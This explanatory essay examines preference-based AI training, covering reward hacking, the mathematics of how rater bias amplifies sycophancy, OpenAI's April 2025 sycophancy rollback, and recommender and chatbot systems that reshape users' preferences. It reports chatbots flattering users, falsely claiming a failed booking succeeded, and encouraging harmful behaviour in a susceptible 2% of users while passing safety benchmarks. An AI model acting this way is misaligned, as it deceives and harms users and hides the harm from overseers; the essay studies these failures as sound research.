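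Karwowski and colleagues found a decline in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments and randomly generated rewards. Developers do not choose rewards at random, and they often correct one that produces bad behaviour. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, but the researchers had built the flawed proxies by hand. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate for deployed chatbots. Marklund and colleagues say that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them.

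The theorems justify checking a trained system separately from its reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deploying it.

### If there is no true reward

All these results compare the proxy with a fixed true reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume one person with a settled utility function, and leave uncertain preferences, limited rationality and disagreement between people to future work. Karwowski and colleagues use the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is undefined if no true reward exists. The theorems do not determine whether to judge the result by people's old values or their new ones if the system changes what they value during training.

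Critics who think people have no true reward therefore cannot cite these theorems as proof that training lowers it. They can still use the theorems to argue that if a true reward exists, optimising an incomplete proxy for it can do harm. They can add that if none exists, preference training lacks the target it is supposed to approximate. A defender of preference training has to answer both objections, even though only one of them can apply.

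Some of the results also change when preferences are incomplete. One example is the rater who thinks candour should count for between 40% and 60% of a eulogy's value, and warmth for the rest. A reward that sets candour at 50% never reverses a ranking on which all the weights in that range agree, even when policies are random. Skalse and colleagues' theorem rules out this kind of safety for complete preferences. However, the reward still makes arbitrary choices where the rater has no ranking.

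A reward that counts only candour is still unsafe for this rater. It would rank a eulogy that scores 9 for candour and 0 for warmth above one that scores 8 for both, although the second is better at every weight the rater accepts. The objection to leaving out warmth therefore holds even if there is no single true reward.

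## How rater approval becomes sycophancy

A reward can also mislead training by counting something it shouldn't, such as agreement with the user. Sycophancy means affirming a user's beliefs, actions or self-image when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. For example, a user might ask whether muscle can turn into fat and add that they think it can. A sycophantic chatbot would agree, even though muscle can't turn into fat. If raters choose sycophantic answers slightly more often than accurate ones, training can make sycophancy far more common than their choices would suggest.

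### How a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy from raters' choices to the learned reward, and from the reward to the trained policy. Take a prompt x in which the user states something false. Let A(x, y) be 1 if response y agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. Because the trained policy reweights responses by exp(β × r) / Z, training changes the rate of agreement by

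covariance(A, exp(β × r)) / Z

where the covariance is calculated over the base policy's responses. A positive covariance means that agreeing responses tend to have higher values of exp(β × r), so training makes agreement more common. If a share p of the base policy's responses agree, the change equals

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over agreeing responses and m₀ is its average over correcting ones. When β is small, this is approximately

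β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Under weak optimisation, agreement therefore rises if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call the difference the mean reward gap.

This gap comes from mixed pairs, in which a rater compares an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 62% of mixed pairs, whichever two answers they see. The gap is then ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. With a gap of 0.5, training has these effects:

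| Optimisation pressure | Agreement if the base rate is 30% | Agreement if the base rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| β = 4 | 76% | 6.9% |
| β = 10 | 98% | 60% |

With a base rate of 30% and β = 4, the chatbot agrees with the false claim more often than the raters preferred agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that there is almost no amplification when the base policy is confident of the right answer, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. The last row shows that strong enough optimisation can amplify agreement even then.

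Best-of-N has a similar formula. The change in agreement is N times the covariance between A and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the given response. Since only the order of the scores matters, a tiny gap in scores can have a large effect. If every agreeing response scored just above every correcting one, the chosen response would agree unless all N responses were corrections. If 30% of the base policy's responses agreed, the chosen response would agree 76% of the time for N = 4 and 99.7% of the time for N = 16. Real scores overlap, so the effect is usually smaller.

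### When a majority for agreement is not enough

Raters can choose agreement in most mixed pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are

0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09

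The one-in-ten answers lose so heavily that they outweigh the many narrow wins, and very weak optimisation makes agreement slightly less common.

Stronger optimisation reverses this result. It soon removes most of the crude answers, and the remaining agreeing answers have a higher reward than the corrections. The base rate of agreement is 30%. Agreement starts to rise once β exceeds about 0.1, and reaches 37% at β = 1 and 66% at β = 4. The mean reward gap is therefore a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak.

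Agreement can also rise and then fall as β increases. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while most corrections score 0 but 5% of them are exceptionally tactful and score 3. Agreement rises from 30% to 37% at β = 1, then falls to 13% at β = 2, because training increasingly favours the tactful corrections.

These examples assume that the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where it can't, in which the average log-odds favour agreement but the fitted reward favours correction. They also prove that the reward gap will still be positive if the bias towards agreement is large enough compared with the model's errors.

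### Tests on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for positive gaps in three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or, after the model's first answer, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 128 responses, half with an instruction to support the user and half with an instruction to put accuracy first.

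Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Responses that corrected the user had the higher average reward on most prompts, so optimisation should have reduced sycophancy on those prompts.

The researchers checked this using Best-of-N on responses from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

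Part of the measured gap may reflect style, because the instruction to support the user probably made answers more encouraging, and a reward model might prefer that tone whether or not the answer was right. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. They also didn't examine the human comparisons used to train the three reward models, so the tests link reward to behaviour but don't show how raters' choices shaped the reward.

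### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which response raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors that a response would be chosen, although raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

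No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. This effect is small in one comparison, but optimisation can enlarge it. If raters chose agreement 56% of the time, optimisation at β = 4 would raise a 30% base rate of agreement to 53%.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions, each with a sycophantic response, a bare correction and a correction that explained the user's mistake. The model scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction 95% of the time. The correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts to make it convincing.

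Human raters also tended to prefer the correction that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. They were judging answers to someone else's question and could not look anything up, so some probably wanted the truth but failed to recognise it. Access to sources would help those raters.

Optimising responses to score well with the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. Best-of-N sampling with the same preference model made another Anthropic model less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or adopt a wrong answer the user suggested.

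Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, argue that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than critics suggest, and often justified. After all, a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had an AI grader score how far responses agreed with users in three datasets. Besides HH-RLHF, they used Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The last column below leaves out ties:

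| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable response, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The first two figures in the last column are close to the 62% in the worked example, so calling the preference weak does not settle how much sycophancy training would produce. But these figures include many cases in which the user was right. For false moral or interpersonal claims, the results vary by dataset. In Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more agreeable response more often, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points.

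Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more, because they share whatever misconception the question contains. The large margin in Chatbot Arena fits this idea. But for contested factual claims, the margin was smaller in Chatbot Arena (7.8 points) than in HH-RLHF (9.8 points), whose crowdworkers only played the part of a user. The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so comparing them can't show whether the conjecture is right.

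Rewarding agreement can lead to sycophancy even when the agreement is justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and so reward agreeing with users who are wrong. The same problem arose with accuracy and reassurance in the eyelid question.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

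OpenAI said on 2 May that the update combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

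OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

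By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

If users reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will probably also do well in an A/B test that measures what users like. The testers could notice the fault because they compared the model with a different standard. OpenAI published no figures separating the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes, so its account is consistent with the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe but doesn't confirm it.

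### Sycophancy in current models

More recent models still give in to users who are wrong, especially in long conversations. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user with a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. This user kept arguing for up to 25 turns, with a new one-sentence challenge each time. The researchers counted a collapse only when the chatbot stated the false belief as a general truth, or failed to give the correct position in its first reply. The table shows results for 100 false beliefs:

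| Model | No correct position at first | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |

The later columns include the failures in the first. Few users argue this persistently, so the figures measure resistance to pressure rather than how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A human annotator agreed with 86% of its verdicts in a sample from this test.

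Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures. Where the researchers could read a model's written reasoning, the correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the note was missing from the reply.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used shorter conversations, with five user messages, and also counted undeserved praise and biased advice. The eight models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27%. The researchers had chosen the scenarios partly for difficulty. When they instructed the models to prioritise accuracy, Astra's failure rate fell to 3% and Gemini's to 7%.

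The same instruction made the models colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings, or overrode their choices, in 41.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in four models without making them colder. But the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

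Measured rates of sycophancy also depend heavily on the judge. In one condition of *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), one AI judge labelled 6.67% of responses sycophantic, and a second judge, given the same responses, labelled 35.30% sycophantic. Those flagged by the second judge included an answer that correctly said camels' humps store fat, not water. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), results also change substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion.

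A model can reasonably change its answer when a user supplies new evidence. *Pander Score* (2026) therefore limits its definition to cases where a model's support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent view more than any such evidence warrants. The rates above can't be combined into a single figure for current models because they rest on different definitions and methods.

### How much preference training contributes

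Sycophancy in a finished model does not necessarily come from its preference data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy throughout the training of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One benchmark tested whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, another whether they matched the user's opinions, and a third whether they protected the user's self-image.

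After supervised training on example answers, but before any preference training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on the opinion benchmark, came from a final stage that rewarded one model for answers that a program could check.

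These results are compatible with the theory, since the direction of the change depends on the prompts and rewards. The researchers also found that in all three model families, the preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, even though the preference stage often did not raise the benchmark scores.

The study is good evidence that preference training is not the only cause of sycophancy, but it may understate the influence of preferences. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the supervised data. Yang and colleagues could not trace this indirect influence because the training details of those models are secret. They also warn that their results may not apply to larger models.

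### Correcting the data or the reward

A defender of preference training can reply that sycophancy is a flaw in the data that developers can correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that agreeing responses aren't preferred mainly in cases where the user needs correcting. Sharma and colleagues found that the existing Claude 2 preference model selected fewer sycophantic responses when they placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation.

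Removing sycophantic examples from the training data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the behaviour can transfer through neutral data, and Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that no training fix is yet established.

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on the reward instead. When the user's claim is false, the developer uses

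corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

In the first worked example, every agreeing answer has an advantage of 0.5, so λ = 0.5. Subtracting this penalty keeps agreement at 30% however large β becomes. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the policy ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers but not the relative probabilities within either group, so training can still make corrections clearer or more polite.

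The penalty does not reduce sycophancy that the base policy already had. A base policy that agrees with false claims 30% of the time will still do so afterwards, and the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that this existing sycophancy could be most of the problem. A larger penalty, with λ = 1 and β = 4, would reduce agreement with false claims to about 5%, but it would also move the policy further from the one that ordinary training produces.

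Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. Agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others. They have not tested the minimal penalty in training, although they cite a 2024 study in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under Best-of-N.

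### Detecting agreement and false claims

To apply the penalty, developers need a detector for agreement, and training can exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps because the answer accepts the false claim without repeating it. With a base rate of 30% and λ = 0.5, these missed answers grow from 3% of all responses to 19% at β = 4, and total agreement rises to 41%. At β = 10, total agreement reaches 87%.

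A detector that mistakes sympathy for agreement would raise false alarms, penalising corrections that acknowledge the user's feelings. Training could then produce the coldness that Pulipaka and colleagues observed when they told models to prioritise accuracy.

Developers must also know when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would teach the chatbot to contradict users who were right. A program can check arithmetic and a doctor can check a medical claim, but nobody has a definitive answer to whether a user was right to stop speaking to a friend. The penalty is therefore best suited to factual errors.

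AI judges could replace human raters, and Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports feedback based on explicit rules or oversight by other models. But the rules can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with criteria that played down those values. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to produce it.

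### Why the correction needs another standard

If sycophancy comes only from raters' mistakes, correcting it is consistent with satisfying their preferences. A rater who wanted an accurate answer and was fooled by a confident but wrong one would presumably welcome the correction.

The case is different if raters know that the user is wrong and still want the chatbot to agree. Agreement is the better answer by the standard of their preferences, and a policy that agrees more often in such cases has improved by that standard. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of the preference distribution rather than a failure of reward modelling. A developer can call the raters' choice a bias only by judging that accuracy should count for more than it did in their comparisons.

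A preferentist could answer that people also have general preferences about how AI should behave. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people most often asked AI to be truthful. On this view, the penalty protects a general preference for truth from choices that conflict with it. This is a reasonable defence, but someone still has to decide which preference should prevail, and the comparisons don't settle that. OpenAI had made such a decision in its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, but it released the April 2025 update without testing whether the model complied.

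## Systems that change the preferences they are scored on

A sycophantic chatbot earns approval by agreeing with what a person already believes. A system can also earn approval by changing what the person wants so that they are easier to please. Preferences are endogenous when they depend partly on the system they are used to judge. For example, a music app may play so much of one genre that a listener comes to prefer it and then rates the app highly for playing it. Such a change can last for years, unlike a preference that someone forms to answer a single question.

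If a system changes someone's preferences, developers have to decide whether to judge the result by the old preferences or the new ones.

### A model in which the reward can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Reinforcement learning usually describes the world by a state s, which changes in response to the system's actions, and scores each action with one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state. It includes anything that affects how the person judges the system, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes an action a, the world and the person change together, with probability

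P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

A person in cognitive state θ scores the system's actions by the reward function R_θ. They can also score actions taken when they are in another state. For example, someone sober can judge what they would want when drunk. Every step therefore has several possible scores, and the developer has to choose which ones count. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

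Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has a single true reward function that stays fixed while their moods and beliefs change. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result as one reason developers could not find such a function even if it existed. In practice, a developer who fitted a reward function to the same person's answers 80 years apart would get two different functions.

### Whose taste should count

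Suppose a recommender system chooses articles for a reader over ten steps. The reader likes local news and gives it 6 points a step, or 60 in all. The system can instead use the first step, which scores 0 points, to show material that gives the reader a taste for celebrity gossip. The reader then gives gossip 10 points at each of the remaining nine steps, for a total of 90. With their old taste, they would have given gossip only 1 point a step, for a total of 9.

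The best policy depends on whose taste the developer uses:

| Taste used to judge each step | Keep serving local news | Change the taste | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present self (the taste at that step) | 60 | 90 | Change the taste |
| Initial self | 60 | 9 | Keep serving local news |
| Final self | 60 | 90 | Change the taste |
| All selves must agree | Accepted as the baseline | Rejected, since the old taste gives it 9 | Keep serving local news |

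Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to being scored on users' current preferences, because each click reflects the user's taste at the time. Scoring them this way rewards these systems for shifting users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy, even though it may look like respect for what people want at each moment.

Scoring the system by the final self's preferences permits even more. Suppose the system serves gossip for nine steps to a reader who still gives it 1 point each time, and changes the reader's taste only at the last step. Scored by that final taste, the system earns the same 90 points, although the reader disliked almost everything they read. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this objective because raters judge a response after reading it, when it has already affected them. The comparison is loose for short replies, and the researchers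 also list RLHF under an objective that covers only one step ahead.

Scoring the system by the initial self's preferences seems safer, since the system gains nothing by making the reader easier to please. A developer uses this objective when they fit a reward to someone's current preferences and then train against it for a long time. However, this objective can preserve a bad starting point. If the reader already had the taste for gossip when the developer fitted the reward, the highest-scoring policy would maintain that taste, and restore it if the reader lost interest. Refitting the reward later might not help, because the system will have kept the reader interested in gossip, and the reader will ask for more of it.

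Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences doesn't always prevent it from influencing them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. An assistant that maximises reward according to his initial preferences pushes him into writing poetry. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him in it.

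### The same numbers in a different story

Either the first or the last row of the table can look right, depending on what the numbers describe. Suppose the reader starts with light thrillers and, after one difficult step, comes to love demanding novels, with every number the same as before. Many people would welcome this change but object to the one that produced a taste for gossip. An objective that uses only the numbers must give both changes the same score.

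Carroll and colleagues make this point with two examples. In one, a system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman, Diana, off her couch. Both people strongly dislike the first intervention, scoring it −100, but value further interventions at 100 once they have changed. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the scores can both leave Bob alone and get Diana to exercise.

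Carroll and colleagues themselves propose the requirement that all selves agree. A policy must be at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could have. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that is Pareto-optimal across the person's selves. In the reading example, with local news as the baseline, gossip would have to score at least 6.7 points a step under the old taste for the change to pass. The rule would therefore approve the change only for a reader who already preferred gossip to local news, and would also block the thriller reader's discovery of demanding novels.

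Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper on how AI should influence preferences, that this rule is trivial because inaction always satisfies it. This overstates the problem, because inaction always passes the first test but fails the second whenever another policy is better for one self and worse for none. Carroll and colleagues do accept that inaction may be the only acceptable policy in many settings, and suggest that developers might then ask whether to build the system.

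Carroll and colleagues examine four other objectives. The first scores the system by the preferences the person would have had without it, so the system isn't rewarded for creating new ones. It still rewards pushing the reluctant poet into poetry, because he would have kept his original ambition without the system. The second is stricter and allows only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have anyway, which in most of the examples rules out everything but inaction. The third counts only the reward one step ahead. The fourth treats one reward function as correct, such as the one the person would have if fully informed. This works if the developer chooses the right function, but the original problem was how to choose it. They conclude that all eight objectives either reward some unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

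### How far ahead the system plans

The incentive to change people often depends on how long the system has to benefit. In the reading example, changing the taste earns 10 points over two steps, while local news earns 12. Over three steps, changing the taste earns 20 and local news earns 18, and the advantage keeps growing with more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two reward functions, where actions have predictable effects and the change is irreversible. A system that maximises present-self reward and plans far enough ahead will change the person if some policy earns a higher long-run average after the change than any policy can earn without it.

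Shortening the horizon would remove this incentive, but it can create another. A clickbait headline gets a click immediately, but it also makes readers trust later recommendations less. A system optimised only for the next step gains from clickbait because the loss of trust falls outside its horizon. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. No single horizon prevents both problems, so developers have to know which kinds of influence are likely in their product.

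### Rewards that depend on context

Some preferences vary with circumstances without changing permanently. The same person may want demanding articles when rested and short videos when tired. A developer could try to represent this with a single reward function that takes the person's condition as an input.

Suppose the best article scores 6 when the reader is rested and the best clip scores 9 when they are tired. A system that can affect the reader's bedtime then scores higher by keeping them up late and showing them clips. It gives the reader what they want in each condition, but steers them into the one where they are easier to please. Carroll and colleagues explain that making the reward depend on cognitive state in this way usually amounts to judging by the present self, with the same incentive to influence people.

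The reader may also have a preference about which condition to be in. If they subtract 4 points for being tired, the clips score only 5 and the incentive disappears. But the developer has to ask about that preference, and the reader may answer differently at midnight than in the morning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that because preferences change and conflict across contexts, they cannot be the target for assistants with a broad scope. The objection is weaker for a narrow tool, such as a translation program, because it has little power over its users' contexts.

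### Models trained on simulated users

Researchers first studied these incentives in recommender systems. In 2020 Krueger and colleagues described how a learning system can change the people or data it learns from, which they called auto-induced distributional shift. Using simulations, Carroll and colleagues in 2022 and Kasirzadeh and Evans in 2023 found that recommenders could learn to shift simulated users' preferences to get better feedback. In these studies, the researchers wrote the rules by which users' preferences changed.

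Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test with chatbots. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected more ratings for the new version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

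Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted support for it. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot claimed the booking had succeeded, because users rated error messages badly and could not see what the tool had done. It also learned to agree with extreme political views.

Most of these results show a chatbot exploiting what users already wanted or did not know. A fourth setting comes closer to changing the user. In it, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Those who did had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot raised its score by changing the users who rated it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because they wrote the good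 experience into the simulation.

They then made only 2% of users in the therapy conversations susceptible, using a short background text that hinted these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. The researchers report that this result did not require such an explicit hint.

A simple calculation shows why such targeting is rewarded and hard to notice. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give +1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice produces an average rating of 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement produces −0.96. A chatbot that can distinguish the two groups and give each the response it prefers averages 1. Targeting raises the average by only 0.04, so a developer who watched average ratings could easily miss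 it.

Standard tests missed the problem too. With 2% of users susceptible, the chatbot scored no worse on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved some of these scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and instead learned to talk users out of making one.

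Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, though these are still small by current standards. The experiments are good evidence that training can produce a model that identifies and exploits a susceptible minority of users, if those users reward harmful behaviour and the model can recognise them. They cannot show how many real users would reward such behaviour. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, because training on longer ones, of up to ten steps, was unstable. The researchers say that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would be expensive and could be unethical.

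### What studies of real users have measured

Kanwal and Tran describe two well-known experiments on Facebook. The first altered the feeds of 689,003 users and shifted the emotions they expressed. In the second, a randomly chosen group lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

These experiments support the claim that platforms can affect people's feelings and attitudes, but they did not test whether an algorithm had learned to produce those effects because doing so improved its score. The simulations test that learning process, but with users whose reactions the researchers chose. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 involved real users and a reward based on their ratings. OpenAI's account describes how those ratings may have changed the model, but gives no measurements of whether the model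 changed what users wanted.

A field study could connect the two by randomly assigning people to a system that learns from their later ratings or to one that does not. Researchers would measure people's preferences outside the product before and after, then check whether any changes had raised the system's score. Measuring satisfaction alone would not be enough, because the reader's ratings go from 6 to 10 whether the articles improve or the reader's taste changes. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, similarly argues that consumer choices are poor evidence of welfare if a system helped create the wants behind them.

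Developers could run an easier check by showing the new recommendations to similar people who have never used the system. If existing users score the recommendations 10 and newcomers score them 1, the improvement in scores depends on some change in the users. The check would not show whether that change was bad, since newcomers might also give low scores to novels they would later learn to enjoy.

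### Education and friendship change preferences too

A defender of preference training can point out that people's preferences change all the time, often for the better. Teachers try to make students enjoy difficult subjects, friends pass on their tastes in music, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. Kanwal and Tran add that preferences change with age, and that people come to like an option more after choosing it. The whole purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot may be to change the user.

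This is a good reply to the view that AI systems should never influence preferences, but it is less effective against the objection to the training incentive. Good teachers don't rely entirely on students' ratings to decide what is worth learning. A teacher whose pay depended only on those ratings would have a reason to make students want easier lessons, and a system trained only on ratings is in a similar position. A friend who tries to change someone's taste also usually knows that person well and can be argued with.

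AI systems also differ from teachers in scale. One company can apply the same policy to millions of people, so a harmful influence that affects 2% of users may reach more people than any teacher could. Developers therefore still need a way to distinguish good influence from bad.

### Tests for legitimate change

The political theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is an influential account of suspect preferences. In the fable behind the title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, because people adjust their wants to what is available without deciding to do so. A recommender could have the same effect by withholding local news until the reader stopped missing it.

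Elster's account suggests that a developer should make the old option easily available again. If the reader returns to local news, the taste for gossip probably depended on the restricted choice. If they stay with gossip, the result is less informative, because either addiction or a well-founded change of mind could explain it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, change people's preferences and can't be fully imagined beforehand. On this view, a reader who has only read thrillers may not know what it would be like to love demanding novels, so their low rating is poor evidence against changing their taste. This argument weakens any rule that lets the initial self veto a change, but it doesn't justify trusting the final self, whose judgment the system may have shaped.

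Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. Applied to the reading example, with weight w on the old taste, the change is worth

9w + 90(1 − w)

If the reader keeps the old taste throughout, local news is worth 60 points, so the change is better only if the old taste has less than 37% of the weight. This compromise is attractive for someone planning their own life, but a system could exploit it by creating stronger tastes. If the new taste gave gossip 20 points a step, the change would come out better with up to 70% of the weight on the old taste. With a strong enough new taste, it would come out better at any fixed weight on the old taste below 100%. The calculation also assumes that a point is worth the same to both selves.

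Kanwal and Tran set limits on influence instead of choosing one self. They propose five constraints on a system that tries to improve a person's well-being:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not regret the course of events when they look back at the end.
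- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement is the same as the final-self test, so the gossip reader passes it. Inner coherence could block the change if gossip conflicted with the reader's wish to be well informed, but a system could remove that conflict by weakening the wish. Epistemic integrity would rule out winning Bob over with false conspiracy theories, but someone can acquire a taste for gossip without believing anything false.

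Much therefore depends on bounded influence, which limits both the distance from the baseline at each step and the total over all steps. If the reader's rating of gossip stays 9 points above the baseline for nine steps, the total is 81. Any lasting change, including a love of reading that a child gets from a tutor, will eventually exceed a fixed total. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system, which would allow that change. They also warn that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

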